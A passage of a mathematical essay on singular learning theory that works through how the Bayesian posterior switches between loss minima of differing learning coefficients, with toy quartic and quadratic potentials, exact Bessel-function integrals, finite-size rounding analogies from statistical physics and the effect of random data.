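1. Start at the minimum with the lowest loss.
2. For every minimum with a higher loss and a smaller λ, divide the increase in loss by the decrease in λ.
3. Move to the minimum with the smallest ratio. The switch between the two happens where log n / n equals that ratio.
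4. Repeat until no minimum has a smaller λ.

For the posterior we also stop once the smallest ratio exceeds 1/e. With N minima the algorithm finds at most N − 1 switches.

### The polygons as points in the plane

In Chen and colleagues' network, the square with one positive bias has loss 0.10417 and, by their estimate, λ = 5. The pentagon (λ = 7) and the hexagon (λ = 8.5) have lower losses. The slope of loss against λ is −0.0177 from the square to the pentagon and −0.0137 from the pentagon to the hexagon, so it increases as the rule requires.

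The pentagon is only just a corner, because the segment from the square to the hexagon passes through a loss of 0.0722 at λ = 7, about 5 per cent above the pentagon's loss. If the pentagon's loss were higher than 0.0722, the leading terms would predict a direct switch from square to hexagon at n = 370. Instead, the posterior favours the pentagon between the two switches calculated earlier, from n = 327 to n = 445, or from n = 380 to n = 601 when the constant terms are included.

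A fourth solution, the pentagon with one positive bias, has λ = 8.5 and loss 0.0618. The positive bias must take one exact value, which removes three free parameters and makes λ 3/2 higher than for the ordinary pentagon. This solution has the same λ as the hexagon but a higher loss, so it can never lead. It still overtakes the ordinary pentagon near n = 1,590, and the slopes from square to pentagon to this solution also rise. Rising slopes are therefore necessary for a sequence of leaders but don't guarantee one.

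Chen and colleagues distinguish local transitions, in which two phases swap places in the posterior ranking, from global transitions, in which the top-ranked phase changes. With their constants, the pentagon with a positive bias has about six billionths of the hexagon's posterior probability when it overtakes the ordinary pentagon, which is too little for any sampler to detect the swap.

### When the degenerate minimum also has the lower loss

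In the usual switch, the posterior moves to a minimum with lower loss and higher λ as n grows. If one minimum has both the lower loss and the smaller λ, then to leading order it has the lower free energy at every n, and no switch occurs.

Chen and colleagues note that no switch to such a minimum is possible if its constant term is also lower, because it then leads from the start. They find the mixed cases harder to judge in general. With one parameter we can work out a mixed case exactly. Put the regular minimum at loss 0.01 and make the quartic well extremely steep:

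0.01 + w² against 10⁸w⁴

with w measured from each minimum and the same prior density at both. The one-parameter integrals are 1.772 n^(−1/2) exp(−0.01n) and 1.813 (10⁸n)^(−1/4), so the odds for the regular minimum are

97.8 n^(−1/4) exp(−0.01n)

| n | Odds for the regular minimum | Its share of the posterior |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 49.8 | 98% |
| 100 | 11.4 | 92% |
| 200 | 3.5 | 78% |
| 315 | 1.0 | 50% |
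| 500 | 0.14 | 12% |

The posterior favors the regular minimum until n is about 315 because its well is wider, even though its loss and its λ are both higher. At n = 315, parameters with loss within 1/n of the minimum extend about 0.056 to either side of the regular minimum and 0.0024 to either side of the quartic one. The quartic well is flatter than w² only where |w| is below 0.0001, and resolving the losses there takes about a hundred million observations. If the two losses were equal, the posterior would favor the regular minimum until n was about 91 million.

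The switch is also simpler than the usual kind, because the odds can cross 1 only once. The log odds in favor of the regular minimum are 4.58 − ¼ log n − 0.01n, and both terms that depend on n decrease as n grows. The regular minimum leads at n = 1 whenever the constant exceeds the loss gap. Lowering the steepness from 10⁸ to 10⁴ moves the switch to n = 110, and at steepness 1 the quartic minimum leads from the first observation. The λ term, −¼ log n, lowers the odds of the regular minimum, and without it the switch would come at n = 458.

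A steepness of 10⁸ is less contrived than it looks, because changing the units of w trades steepness for prior density. A quartic well of steepness 1 gives the same odds if the prior density there is 100 times lower. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* notes in a footnote that changing the prior can delay or eliminate a switch. The prior can also create a switch where the leading terms allow none.

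We can show the constants in the plane as well. Dividing the free energy by log n instead of n gives

(n/log n) L + λ + c/log n

so a constant term c has the same effect as adding c/log n to λ. The quartic minimum's constant is 4.58 higher than the regular one's, which at n = 315 is equivalent to 0.80 of λ. Its point effectively moves from 0.25 to 1.05, well to the right of the regular minimum at 0.5. As n grows the point drifts back toward its true position, but the posterior has switched long before it arrives.

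### Equal learning coefficients

If two minima have the same λ, as two regular minima in one parameter do, one point lies directly above the other, and the leading terms always favor the lower one. Any switch between them comes from the constants alone, at n = c/ΔL, as in Carroll's modified loss.

The multiplicity m can also produce a switch. Compare a straight valley, with loss w₁², and the cross w₁²w₂², each on its own square from −1 to 1 with the same prior density. Both have λ = 1/2, but m is 1 for the valley and 2 for the cross. Dividing the integrals already found for them gives the odds for the cross at equal loss:

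(log n + 1.96)/2

These odds are 3.3 at n = 100 and 7.9 at n = 1,000,000. They reach 10 at about 68 million observations and 100 at about 10^86. The posterior concentrates on the cross as n goes to infinity, but with any realistic amount of data the valley still has a noticeable share.

The advantage from m is so small that a small loss gap is enough to reverse it. If we raise the loss at the cross to 0.01, the odds in its favor peak at 2.0 near n = 20 and fall to 1 at n = 122. The approximate formulas are inaccurate here.

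| Terms included | Switch between the cross and the valley |
|---|---|
| λ log n | none |
| λ log n and log log n | 163 |
| λ log n, log log n and the constant terms | 78 |
| Exact integral | 122 |

The quartic and quadratic wells of steepness 1, with the same loss gap of 0.01, also switched at n = 122. This is partly because the factor (log n + 1.96)/2 is 3.4 at that sample size, about the same as the effect of a difference of 0.25 in λ. The equivalent difference in λ shrinks to 0.19 at n = 10,000 and 0.15 at n = 1,000,000. Over a limited range of n, it would be hard to tell an extra unit of multiplicity from a moderately smaller λ.

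In *Programs as Singularities*, two Turing machines that both solve a task make the same predictions, so their losses are equal on every data set and their points lie on one horizontal line. The paper's expansion stops at λ log n, with an error of order log log n. This is enough to rank machines with different λ, but if two machines have the same λ, the term that decides between them is part of the error.

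### Three minima in sequence

Now take three minima, each on its own square from −1 to 1, with the same prior density everywhere:

| Minimum | Loss potential on its square | λ | m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quartic cross | 0.05 + w₁⁴w₂⁴ | 1/4 | 2 |
| Quartic bowl | 0.001 + w₁⁴ + w₂⁴ | 1/2 | 1 |
| Quadratic bowl | w₁² + w₂² | 1 | 1 |

The rules for sums and products give these learning coefficients. *Programs as Singularities* also gives an upper bound. We plot the powers in each term as a point, so w₁⁴w₂⁴ becomes (4, 4), and w₁⁴ + w₂⁴ becomes (4, 0) and (0, 4). We then shade the convex hull of the points and everything above it or to its right. If the diagonal enters the shaded region at (s, s), then λ is at most 1/s. For the three minima, s is 4, 2 and 1, so the bounds are 1/4, 1/2 and 1, which equal the learning coefficients.

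Relative to the quadratic bowl, the ratio of the difference in loss to the difference in λ is 0.001/0.5 = 0.002 for the quartic bowl and 0.05/0.75 = 0.067 for the quartic cross. The quartic bowl has the smaller ratio, so it leads just before the quadratic bowl, and the two switch at n = 4,170, where log n / n = 0.002. The ratio between the quartic bowl and the cross is 0.049/0.25 = 0.196, which is below 1/e, so they switch at n = 13. The leading terms therefore predict that the cross leads until n = 13, the quartic bowl from 13 to 4,170, and the quadratic bowl afterward.

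The posterior's preference between the cross and the quadratic bowl also switches at n = 62, but by then it favors the quartic bowl over both, so this is another local transition.

The posterior favors the quartic bowl over some range of n only because that bowl's loss is low enough. The segment from the cross to the quadratic bowl passes through a loss of 0.033 at λ = 1/2. If the quartic bowl's loss is above that, the posterior switches directly from the cross to the quadratic bowl at n = 62. If its loss is just below 0.033, the posterior favors it only over a short range. With a loss of 0.03, that range would be from about n = 48 to n = 71.

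### How far the constants move the first switch

The one-parameter integrals give the weights of the two bowls, 3.286/√n and π/n, up to the common prior density. For the cross, the method used for w₁²w₂² gives

0.906 n^(−1/4) (log n + 4.23)

4.23 is −ψ(1/4), which is larger than log n until n is about 69. Multiplying each weight by exp(−nL) gives the posterior shares.

| n | Quartic cross | Quartic bowl | Quadratic bowl |
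|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 57% | 30% | 13% |
| 33 | 46% | 46% | 8% |
| 100 | 5% | 86% | 9% |
| 500 | 0% | 93% | 7% |
| 4,220 | 0% | 50% | 50% |

The first switch occurs at n = 33, two and a half times the value that the leading terms predict. The second occurs at n = 4,220, within about 1 per cent of the predicted value.

| Terms included | First switch | Second switch |
|---|---|---|
| λ log n | 13 | 4,170 |
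| λ log n and log log n | 47 | 4,170 |
| λ log n, log log n and the constant terms | none | 4,220 |
| Exact integrals | 33 | 4,220 |

The third row, the full asymptotic formula, is the worst of the approximations for the first switch. It keeps the cross's small leading coefficient but omits the 4.23 that compensates for it at these sample sizes, so it puts the quartic bowl ahead at every n.

The derivative of the switching equation shows why the two switches differ so much in reliability. A change of one unit in free energy moves the first switch, near n = 13, by about 33 observations, more than twice the predicted switching point. The same change moves the second switch, near n = 4,170, by about 1,140 observations, or 27 per cent.

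Changing the prior also has large effects. The exact odds for the cross against the quartic bowl peak at just under 2, near n = 8, so if the prior density on the cross's square is half that on the quartic bowl's, the cross never leads and the first switch disappears. If it is ten times that on the quartic bowl's, the first switch moves to n = 88. A tenfold change in the relative prior density of the two bowls moves the second switch to about n = 1,350 or 6,760, depending on which bowl it favors. Lengthening the cross's arms by doubling the side of its square, at the same prior density, moves the first switch from n = 33 to 47.

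The constants also affect which minima never hold the largest share of the posterior. By the exact integrals, the cross and the quadratic bowl tie at n = 85 instead of 62, and the quartic bowl holds the largest share at some sample size only if its loss is below 0.027, not 0.033. A quartic bowl with a loss of 0.03 would therefore never hold the largest share, although the leading terms predict that it would. It would still hold 27 per cent of the posterior at n = 85, against 36 per cent for each of the others. The convex hull shows only which phase has the largest share, and at sample sizes this small the other phases can still hold a good part of the posterior.

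## Two minima that merge into one degenerate minimum

So far every minimum has stayed in place while the posterior moved between minima as n grew. Minima can also move when the problem itself changes, for instance when the true distribution shifts, and two regular minima can then meet and form a degenerate one. The simplest loss potential that does this is

K(w) = (w² − a²)²

with minima at w = −a and w = a. It is the expected loss of a normal model with mean w² and variance 1/2 when the data come from that model with mean a². Both minima give the same distribution, so under a symmetric prior each holds half of the posterior.

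For any a > 0, the loss near each minimum is about 4a²v², where v is the distance from that minimum, so the learning coefficient λ is 1/2. At a = 0 the loss is w⁴ and λ = 1/4. So λ jumps at a = 0, but the posterior can't change abruptly between a = 0 and a = 0.000001 at any realistic sample size.

### One variable in place of two

Substitute w = n^(−1/4) u, and write s = a n^(1/4). Then nK = (u² − s²)², so

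Z(n) = ∫ exp(−nK(w)) dw = n^(−1/4) G(s), where G(s) = ∫ exp(−(u² − s²)²) du

Apart from the factor n^(−1/4), the integral depends on the sample size and the distance between the minima only through s. Here s⁴ = na⁴, which is n times the height of the barrier at w = 0.

To find G, multiply out the exponent and expand exp(2s²u²) as a power series. Each term is a Gamma integral, ∫ u^(2k) exp(−u⁴) du = ½Γ(k/2 + 1/4). The terms with even k add up to one modified Bessel function and those with odd k to another:

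G(s) = (πs/2) exp(−s⁴/2) [I_(−1/4)(s⁴/2) + I_(1/4)(s⁴/2)]

Here I_ν is the modified Bessel function of the first kind, which grows exponentially and is available in most numerical software. For small s, G is close to 2Γ(5/4) = 1.813, the value of the quartic integral. For large s, G is close to √π/s, which gives Z ≈ √π/(a√n), the sum of the contributions from two quadratic wells. The two limiting formulas are equal at na⁴ = 0.914.

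The effective exponent, −d log Z / d log n, shows which formula applies at a given n. It equals n times the posterior average of the loss, and in a pure power well it is exactly λ. The table lists its values for a = 0.1.

| n | na⁴ | Posterior density at w = 0, relative to w = ±a | Effective exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 99% | 0.223 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 90% | 0.210 |
| 2,500 | 0.25 | 78% | 0.240 |
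| 10,000 | 1 | 37% | 0.417 |
| 20,000 | 2 | 14% | 0.546 |
| 40,000 | 4 | 2% | 0.579 |
| 100,000 | 10 | 0.005% | 0.525 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 0% | 0.502 |

At n = 1,000 the density is nearly level between the minima, and the posterior has a single broad hump about as wide as that of a quartic well. The posterior splits into two peaks only when n is of order 1/a⁴. In the normal model, this is also the sample size needed to distinguish the mean from zero. At n = 10,000 the true mean a² is 0.01, and the sample mean has a standard error of 0.007.

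As na⁴ grows, the exponent first falls from 1/4 to about 0.208 near na⁴ = 0.07, because (w² − a²)² is lower than w⁴ wherever w² exceeds a²/2, and most of the posterior lies there when n is small. It then rises to 0.584 near na⁴ = 3.4 before falling back towards 1/2. It exceeds 1/2 because the ridge between the minima still holds some probability, and the loss of that probability as n grows adds to the shrinkage of the wells. For large na⁴ the exponent is about 1/2 + 3/(16na⁴). An estimate of λ from the slope of the free energy at n = 40,000 would be above the learning coefficient at either limit.

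Watanabe's expansion holds for each fixed a, but its constant term contains log a, which goes to minus infinity as the minima merge. For a = 0.1 and n = 100, the leading-order formula √π/(a√n) gives 1.77, while the true integral is 0.61. For the same a and n = 10,000, the formula is 10 per cent too low.

### A single well that flattens

The loss εw² + w⁴ has one minimum, which is regular for ε > 0 and quartic at ε = 0. Rescaling in the same way leaves an integral that depends only on ε√n, so the change comes at n of order 1/ε². The limiting formulas agree at nε² = 0.914, the same number as before. The two losses are closely related, because (w² − a²)² is w⁴ − 2a²w² plus a constant, which is the single well with ε = −2a². Changing the sign of ε changes the sign of the odd terms in the power series, so the two Bessel functions are subtracted instead of added. Up to a constant factor, their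 difference is K_(1/4), the modified Bessel function of the second kind:

Z(n) = ½ √ε exp(z) K_(1/4)(z), where z = nε²/8

Physicists know this integral as a toy version of quantum field theory. Munasinghe (2022), in *Closed-Form Solutions of Zero Dimensional φ4-Field Theory Using Bessel Functions*, derives the formula with a hyperbolic-sine substitution, having found it quoted elsewhere without proof. The same derivation gives the average of w², and from it we get the effective exponent:

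1/4 + z (K_(3/4)(z) / K_(1/4)(z) − 1)

This time the exponent rises steadily but slowly. With ε = 0.01, it is 0.27 at n = 100, 0.37 at n = 10,000 and 0.49 at n = 1,000,000.

Munasinghe also gives two series for the integral. The one that starts from the quartic well converges for every n, while the one that starts from the quadratic well, in powers of 1/(nε²) in the present notation, diverges for every n. At nε² = 10 the first terms of the divergent series are 1 − 0.075 + 0.033 − 0.027 + 0.033, and the true value is 0.9445. No partial sum comes closer than about 1.4 per cent, so extra correction terms can't fix the quadratic approximation while the well is still changing shape.

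### True distributions close to a singularity

Real data rarely come from a distribution exactly at a singularity, so Watanabe and Shun-ichi Amari, a neuroscientist and mathematician at RIKEN, studied true distributions close to one. In *Learning Coefficients of Layered Models When the True Distribution Mismatches the Singularities* (2003), they let the true distribution approach the singularity as n grows, keeping the expected loss at the singularity, relative to the true distribution, equal to c/n for a constant c. In the double well, the singular point w = 0 has loss a⁴, so c corresponds to na⁴.

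In the conference version, *The Effect of Singularities in a Learning Machine*, Watanabe and Amari use a regression model whose output is a(b₁e₁(x) + … + b_N e_N(x)) plus noise, where the e_j are fixed orthonormal functions. The model predicts zero if a = 0 or if every b_j = 0, and these two sets cross as the lines did for w₁²w₂². Replacing each product ab_j with a single parameter gives a regular model with N parameters and a coefficient of N/2.

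They calculate the average prediction error on new data, multiplied by n. At c = 0 it is 1/2, and it approaches N/2 as c grows, with the expansion

N/2 − (N − 1)(N − 3)/(4c)

- For N = 2 the error exceeds the regular model's once c is above about 3.9.
- For N = 3 it does so only when c is between about 7 and 23.
- For N of 4 or more it is smaller than the regular model's at every c.

The N = 2 case overshoots much like the double well, but they agree only qualitatively, because Watanabe and Amari average over random samples and the double well here uses the expected loss. Still, a true distribution near a singularity can be harder to learn than one far away, so the advantage of a small λ doesn't simply fade with distance.

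They also point out that if c stays fixed while n grows, Bayesian model comparison eventually selects the smaller model y = 0 with probability one, whatever c is, because the larger model lowers the total loss by only about c while its extra free energy grows like log n. This can take many observations. For example, suppose the double well, with a uniform prior on the interval from −1 to 1, is compared with a model that fixes w = 0. With na⁴ held at 1, the fixed model is preferred once n passes 52, but with na⁴ held at 10, it is preferred only after about 10^16 observations.

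Mixtures of distributions behave the same way. For an equal mixture of two normal distributions with variance 1, means ±μ and true means ±μ₀, the expected loss is approximately (μ² − μ₀²)²/4 when μ and μ₀ are small, which is again a double well. With μ₀ = 0.1, it takes on the order of 40,000 observations to distinguish the mixture from a single normal distribution. Moving the means ten times closer together multiplies this number by 10^4, because the two distributions differ in their variance, a second moment, and the loss depends on the square of that difference. *Optimal rates for finite mixture estimation* (2015) describes a much harder case, in which two different three-component mixtures have the same first four moments. Because they first differ in the fifth moment, shrinking both until their components are ten times closer multiplies the number of observations needed to tell them apart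 by 10^10.

### Carroll's merging minima

Carroll also has an example in which minima merge, a variation on his equal-loss potential:

K(w; θ) = (w + (1 − θ))² (w − (1 − θ))⁴

As θ increases from 0 to 1, the quadratic and quartic minima move toward the origin. At θ = 1 they merge and the loss is w⁶, so λ = 1/6, smaller than the 1/2 and 1/4 of the separate minima. Carroll describes the merged minimum as a new most singular point and calls the change a second-order phase transition.

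As in the equal-loss example, n times the barrier height depends only on n times the sixth power of the distance between the minima, so the posterior separates them when n is of order 1/(1 − θ)⁶. After that the effective exponent approaches 1/4. At θ = 0.9 the minima are 0.2 apart, the barrier is 0.0000014 high, and n times its height reaches 1 at about 712,000 observations. Carroll admits in a footnote that it is slightly disingenuous to call the two regions phases when they are almost touching, since each minimum then affects the other's region. At θ = 0.9 this applies to any sample much smaller than a million.

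### First-order and second-order

Carroll takes his terms from physics. He defines a phase transition as a change in the structure of the global minima of the free energy as some setting varies, which often appears as a discontinuity in the free energy or one of its derivatives. In a first-order transition, a different phase comes to have the lowest free energy, as when a minimum with a lower loss replaces one with a slightly higher loss. He gives two examples of second-order transitions instead of a general definition. In a merge, two separate phases become one at a critical setting, and in a creation, a new local minimum appears. The reverse of a creation is a destruction.

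On his research page, *Singular Learning Theory (SLT)*, Carroll says he found both kinds in small neural networks in his 2021 master's thesis by varying the true distribution. In one of them, a destruction, he scaled up one weight of the true network, and samples from one phase disappeared from the posterior when the scale factor reached about 2. This shows that the phase lost its probability, but counting samples can't reveal a discontinuity in a derivative.

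At finite n, log Z has derivatives of every order in both a and n, because the power series for G converges for every s and its sum is positive. The same is true for any loss potential that is a polynomial in w and the setting, if the parameters fill a bounded region, because we can then differentiate under the integral sign any number of times. In Carroll's example with a loss gap, the free energy of the whole model has no kink at n ≈ 17. The kink he points to there appears if we instead take the lower of the two local free energies at each n.

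A discontinuity can appear in the limit of infinite n. Let the true mean in the normal model be any number m, so that K(w) = (w² − m)². For negative m the model can't reach the true mean, and its best parameter is w = 0, with loss m². For positive m there are two minima with loss zero. As n grows, the free energy per observation approaches the lowest loss, whose second derivative in m is 2 for m < 0 and 0 for m > 0. The first derivative is continuous, so this is a second-order transition in the derivative sense. At finite n the second derivative depends only on m√n:

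| m√n | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second derivative of the free energy per observation | 1.81 | 1.46 | 0.44 | −0.21 |

For larger m√n it returns to zero from below. At n = 10,000, most of the drop therefore happens between m = −0.01 and m = 0.02. This interval narrows in proportion to 1/√n as n grows, but the drop never becomes a jump at any finite n.

Carroll's merging example doesn't meet the derivative criterion even in this limit, because its lowest loss is zero at every θ, and so is its limiting free energy per observation. Only the coefficient of log n changes, from 1/4 for θ < 1 to 1/6 at θ = 1. "Second-order" therefore refers here to the merging of the two minima.

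Even when the integral is smooth, a peak can still mark where the change happens. In *Thermodynamic Response Functions in Singular Bayesian Models*, Plummer (2026) raises the likelihood to a power β. When K replaces the random loss, this has the same effect as multiplying n by β. Plummer tracks the posterior average of a quantity and its "susceptibility", which is β times its variance. In a symmetric two-component mixture, for example, the quantity can be |μ|, the distance of the means from zero. In sampling experiments on a mixture, a low-rank regression and a small neural network, the averages change smoothly with β and the susceptibility peaks near the change, which Plummer calls "phase-transition-like".

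In the double well, the posterior average of |w| is n^(−1/4) (√π/2)(1 + erf(s²))/G(s), where erf is the error function. The variance of |w| follows from this average and the average of w². With a fixed, n times the variance rises to a peak of about 0.20/a² near na⁴ = 3 and then settles at 0.125/a². The peak comes at about the same sample size as the overshoot in the effective exponent.

Under a symmetric prior, the exact mixture posterior gives both modes equal probability at every β, although Plummer also describes it as concentrating on one of them as β increases. |μ| has the same value at both modes, so it can't show which mode a sample came from. The peak marks where the two modes separate.

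## Why the switch is gradual at finite sample size

Chen and colleagues and *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* both put "jump" in quotation marks when they describe how the posterior moves between phases at a critical sample size. The quotation marks are fair because the switch is gradual at finite sample size. When the posterior moved from the cross to the quadratic bowl, the cross's share fell from 90 per cent at n = 180 to 10 per cent at n = 704, with the switching point at n = 458.

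The switch is gradual for two reasons. Even if the loss equals its average K exactly, a single posterior splits its probability between both phases over a range of n. With real data the loss is also random, so the posterior can favor different phases for different data sets of the same size.

### The width of the switch

Take two phases with equal multiplicities, and let A be the one with the higher loss and the smaller learning coefficient. The log of the odds for A is Δλ log n + c − nΔL, and its derivative with respect to log n is Δλ − nΔL. At the switching point nΔL equals Δλ log n_c + c, so the slope there is

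−(Δλ(log n_c − 1) + c)

A share of 90 per cent means odds of 9 to 1. To take A from 90 to 10 per cent, the log odds must fall by 2 log 9, or about 4.4. If the slope stayed constant, the fall would take

width in log n ≈ 4.4 / (Δλ(log n_c − 1) + c)

With Δλ = 1 and c = 0, the relative width is 0.74 for a switch at n = 1,000 and 0.34 for a switch at n = 1,000,000, so a thousand times more data only roughly halves it. For A to fall from 90 to 10 per cent of the posterior, n has to grow by a factor of 2.1 in the first case and 1.4 in the second.

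The width in observations is 4.4/(ΔL − Δλ/n_c), slightly more than 4.4/ΔL. When the loss gap ΔL is smaller, the switch therefore takes more observations, but they are a smaller fraction of n_c.

For the cross and the bowl, a straight-line approximation in log n underestimates the width of the switch. The multiplicity of the cross adds log(log n + 1.96) to the log odds, so their slope in log n at the switching point, n = 458, is 0.5 + 0.12 − 4.58 = −3.96. The predicted width is 1.11, a factor of 3.0 in n, but the actual range is 180 to 704, a factor of 3.9. The approximation is poor because the slope steepens from −1.2 to −6.4 over this range. A straight line in n fits better. The log odds fall by 0.0086 per observation at the switching point, which gives a predicted range of 204 to 712.

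The formula also assumes that phase A reaches 90 per cent of the posterior. The quartic well never did when it competed with a quadratic well at a loss gap of 0.01. Its share peaked at 64 per cent at n = 25 and fell to 10 per cent only near n = 370.

### Sharper switches need more parameters

The width is inversely proportional to Δλ, apart from the constant. For a smooth loss with d parameters and a positive prior, the learning coefficient of an interior minimum lies between 0 and d/2, so Δλ is less than d/2. The next table gives the sample sizes at which A's share falls to 90 and then to 10 per cent, with c = 0 and the switching point at n = 1,000.

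| Δλ | Fewest parameters | Highest share of A | 90% to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 1 | 73% | never reaches 90% |
| 1/2 | 2 | 88% | never reaches 90% |
| 1 | 3 | 98% | 611 to 1,363 |
| 2 | 5 | over 99.9% | 811 to 1,183 |
| 10 | 21 | over 99.9% | 963 to 1,037 |
| 50 | 101 | over 99.9% | 993 to 1,007 |

At this sample size, the switch is gradual with one or two parameters unless the constants favor A, but it can look like a jump with a hundred parameters.

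Chen and colleagues' network lies between these extremes. The pentagon and the hexagon differ by 1.5 in λ. With their constants, and ignoring all other phases, the pentagon's posterior share falls from 90 per cent at n = 477 to 10 per cent at n = 721. They compute their theoretical plot the same way, dividing exp(−f) for each phase, where f is the approximate free energy, by the sum of exp(−f) over all phases. The plot shows a gradual crossing even though it uses no random data.

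### Rounded transitions in finite physical systems

Physicists see the same effect when a material changes phase. According to *Simulations in statistical physics and biology*, thermodynamic quantities become continuous and rounded in a system of finite size. Mueller, Johnston and Janke (2014), in *Multicanonical analysis of the plaquette-only gonihedric Ising model and its dual*, describe the rounding with a model that has only two kinds of state. A lattice of L^d magnetic spins is either in one of q equivalent ordered phases or in a disordered phase, with nothing in between. Near the transition, the log of the ratio of the time spent in ordered phases to the time spent in the disordered one is

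log q + L^d Δe (β − β∞)

where β is the inverse temperature, β∞ is its value at the transition in an infinite lattice, and Δe is the energy difference per site.

The posterior follows the same formula near n_c, with n in place of β, because n multiplies the loss in the exponent just as β multiplies the energy. The slope of the log odds in n is exactly the difference between the posterior average losses of the two phases. At n = 458 the average loss is 0.0108 for the cross and 0.0022 for the bowl, and the difference is the 0.0086 per observation used above.

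In the lattice, the slope is proportional to the number of sites, so the range of temperatures over which both phases appear shrinks like 1/L^d. The posterior has no separate volume to increase. The relative width of its transition is 4.4 divided by the product of n_c and the difference in average loss. At even odds, that product equals the difference between the two phases' divergences from the prior, which is 3.96 for the cross and the bowl. This difference in divergence grows like Δλ log n_c, whereas the corresponding entropy difference in a lattice grows in proportion to the number of sites. The number of parameters, which limits Δλ, therefore corresponds to the number of sites more closely than n does.

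The constant c contains a counterpart to log q. A second copy of the cross, with the same prior density, would add log 2 to the log odds and delay the switch by about 80 observations. In the lattice that Mueller and colleagues simulate, q is 2^(3L), so log q grows with L. The transition temperature therefore shifts by order 1/L² instead of the usual 1/L³.

The two-state model also predicts a peak in the specific heat, which is proportional to the variance of the energy. To leading order, the peak is where the phases have equal weight. The corresponding quantity for the posterior is the variance of the total loss nK. In the cross and bowl example, this variance peaks at about 5.9 near n = 570, well past the switching point at 458, and then falls to 1, the bowl's own variance. The peak comes after the switching point because the difference in total loss between the phases keeps growing with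 n while their shares change.

A jump does appear if we look only at the leading phase. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) studies a Bayesian model in which an attention layer learns to copy, and finds that the most probable value of a summary variable jumps at a critical sample size. It takes the free energy from the lower of two competing values, which produces a kink where the two are equal. With the cross and the bowl, the leading phase also changes abruptly at n = 458, but the shares move by only about 0.2 percentage points per observation there. The paper adds that such a transition is hard to anticipate from smooth measures of progress. In the cross-and-bowl example there is some warning, since the bowl already holds 10 per cent of the posterior at n = 180.

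*Quenched Ensemble Sampling* (2026) tests directly for coexisting phases by reconstructing the posterior distribution of the energy (the total training loss) and looking for two peaks with a valley between them. A valley that deepens as the system grows indicates a first-order transition. The neural network posteriors it examines show no evidence of a phase transition. However, the method smooths out features narrower than a few units of log probability, and the average total losses of the cross and the bowl differ by only 4 at the switch. The test could easily miss a switch with such a small Δλ.

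The lattice has no quenched disorder, meaning that its energy function contains no random quantities that stay fixed while the spins change. A posterior computed from real data has quenched disorder because the data set is random but stays fixed while the parameters vary.

### A quartic minimum with real data

The effect of the data is easiest to calculate with observations that have unit Gaussian noise. Suppose the model is normal with mean g(w) and variance 1, and the true mean is 0. Let X̄ be the sample mean of n observations and Z = √n X̄, which has a standard normal distribution for every n. Expanding the squares in the log likelihood gives the total empirical loss, measured from that of the true distribution:

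nK_n(w) = n g(w)²/2 − √n Z g(w)

The first term is nK(w), and the second is the random part that the earlier examples left out.

For g = w² the expected loss is w⁴/2, with λ = 1/4. Substituting w = n^(−1/4) u removes n from the exponent, so under a flat prior on the whole line

∫ exp(−nK_n(w)) dw = n^(−1/4) A(Z), where A(Z) = ∫ exp(−u⁴/2 + Zu²) du

This holds exactly at every n. The exponent is −1/4 for every data set, and the randomness affects only the constant A(Z). Setting Z = 0 gives the integral with the average loss.

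The data also determine the shape of the posterior. Completing the square gives

K_n(w) = (w² − X̄)²/2 − X̄²/2

The posterior has one peak at w = 0 if the sample mean X̄ is negative, and two peaks at w = ±√X̄ if it is positive. Each case occurs in half of all data sets, although the expected loss always has a single minimum. With two peaks, this is the double well of the merging example, with X̄ in place of a². Here more data do not separate the peaks any further, because n times the barrier height is Z²/2 for every n. In about 8 per cent of data sets, the posterior has two peaks and this product exceeds 1.

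For comparison, the regular minimum g = w has the integral √(2π/n) exp(Z²/2). The table gives the change in the log of each integral relative to Z = 0.

| Z | Peaks for g = w² | A(Z) | Change for g = w² | Change for g = w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | one | 1.17 | −0.61 | +2.00 |
| −1 | one | 1.49 | −0.37 | +0.50 |
| 0 | one | 2.16 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | two | 4.17 | +0.66 | +0.50 |
| 2 | two | 14.74 | +1.92 | +2.00 |

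The regular model can match a sample mean of either sign, so its integral increases as the sample mean moves away from zero in either direction, but the model with mean w² cannot match a negative sample mean.

In Watanabe's expansion, these changes are part of the random remainder. Levine notes that the remainder's limit for a regular model with d parameters is a constant minus half a chi-squared variable with d degrees of freedom, and that the limit for a singular model is generally not Gaussian. With their signs reversed, the two columns of changes are examples of these two cases.

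### What this does to two minima of equal loss

The potential (w+1)²(w−1)⁴ has one regular and one quartic minimum that give the same predictions, so the posterior weight near each depends on the same sample mean. The model's mean is proportional to the distance from the minimum near w = −1, and to the square of the distance near w = 1. To leading order, the data therefore multiply the odds for the quartic minimum by A(Z)/(A(0) exp(Z²/2)).

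At n = 100, the average loss gives odds of 9.2 to 1 in favour of the quartic minimum. With the random factor included, the odds are about 10.8 to 1 for Z = 1, 3.9 to 1 for Z = −1 and 0.7 to 1 for Z = −2. The quadratic minimum leads in about 3 per cent of data sets at n = 100, although it never leads with the average loss. If Z stayed at −2, the quartic minimum would need roughly 500 observations to overtake it. The random factor can therefore change which minimum leads at ordinary sample sizes, even though n^(1/4) eventually outweighs it.

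### A higher-loss phase with real data

Phases with different losses make different predictions, and the data then have a much larger effect. Let the higher-loss phase have mean g(x) = μ + κx⁴ near its minimum at x = 0, with μ and κ positive. Its expected loss is

K(x) = μ²/2 + μκx⁴ + κ²x⁸/2

The minimum is quartic, and its loss is ΔL = μ²/2 above that of a phase that reproduces the true mean of 0. When μ is positive, the cross term in the squared mean dominates near the minimum, so the loss rises with the same power as the mean. A quartic minimum therefore requires a fourth power in the mean, whereas w² was enough at zero loss. A mean of μ + κx² would give a regular minimum.

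Putting this g into the empirical loss gives

nK_n(x) = nμ²/2 − √n μZ + nκ(μ − X̄)x⁴ + …

The term √n μZ doesn't depend on x, so it passes straight into the log odds. Its standard deviation is √n μ, and since μ² = 2ΔL, this equals

√(2nΔL)

The well also changes shape, because its steepness is proportional to μ − X̄ instead of μ. When X̄ exceeds μ, x = 0 is a local minimum of the likelihood. With ΔL = 0.01, μ is 0.141, and this happens in about 8 per cent of data sets at n = 100 and about one in 800 at n = 458.

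The cross has the same random term if its mean is μ + κw₁²w₂². At n = 458 and ΔL = 0.01, this term has a standard deviation of about 3.0, and a deviation of that size is enough to move this switch by about 350 observations.

The next table keeps only this random term and compares the average-loss calculation with the fraction of data sets in which the cross leads.

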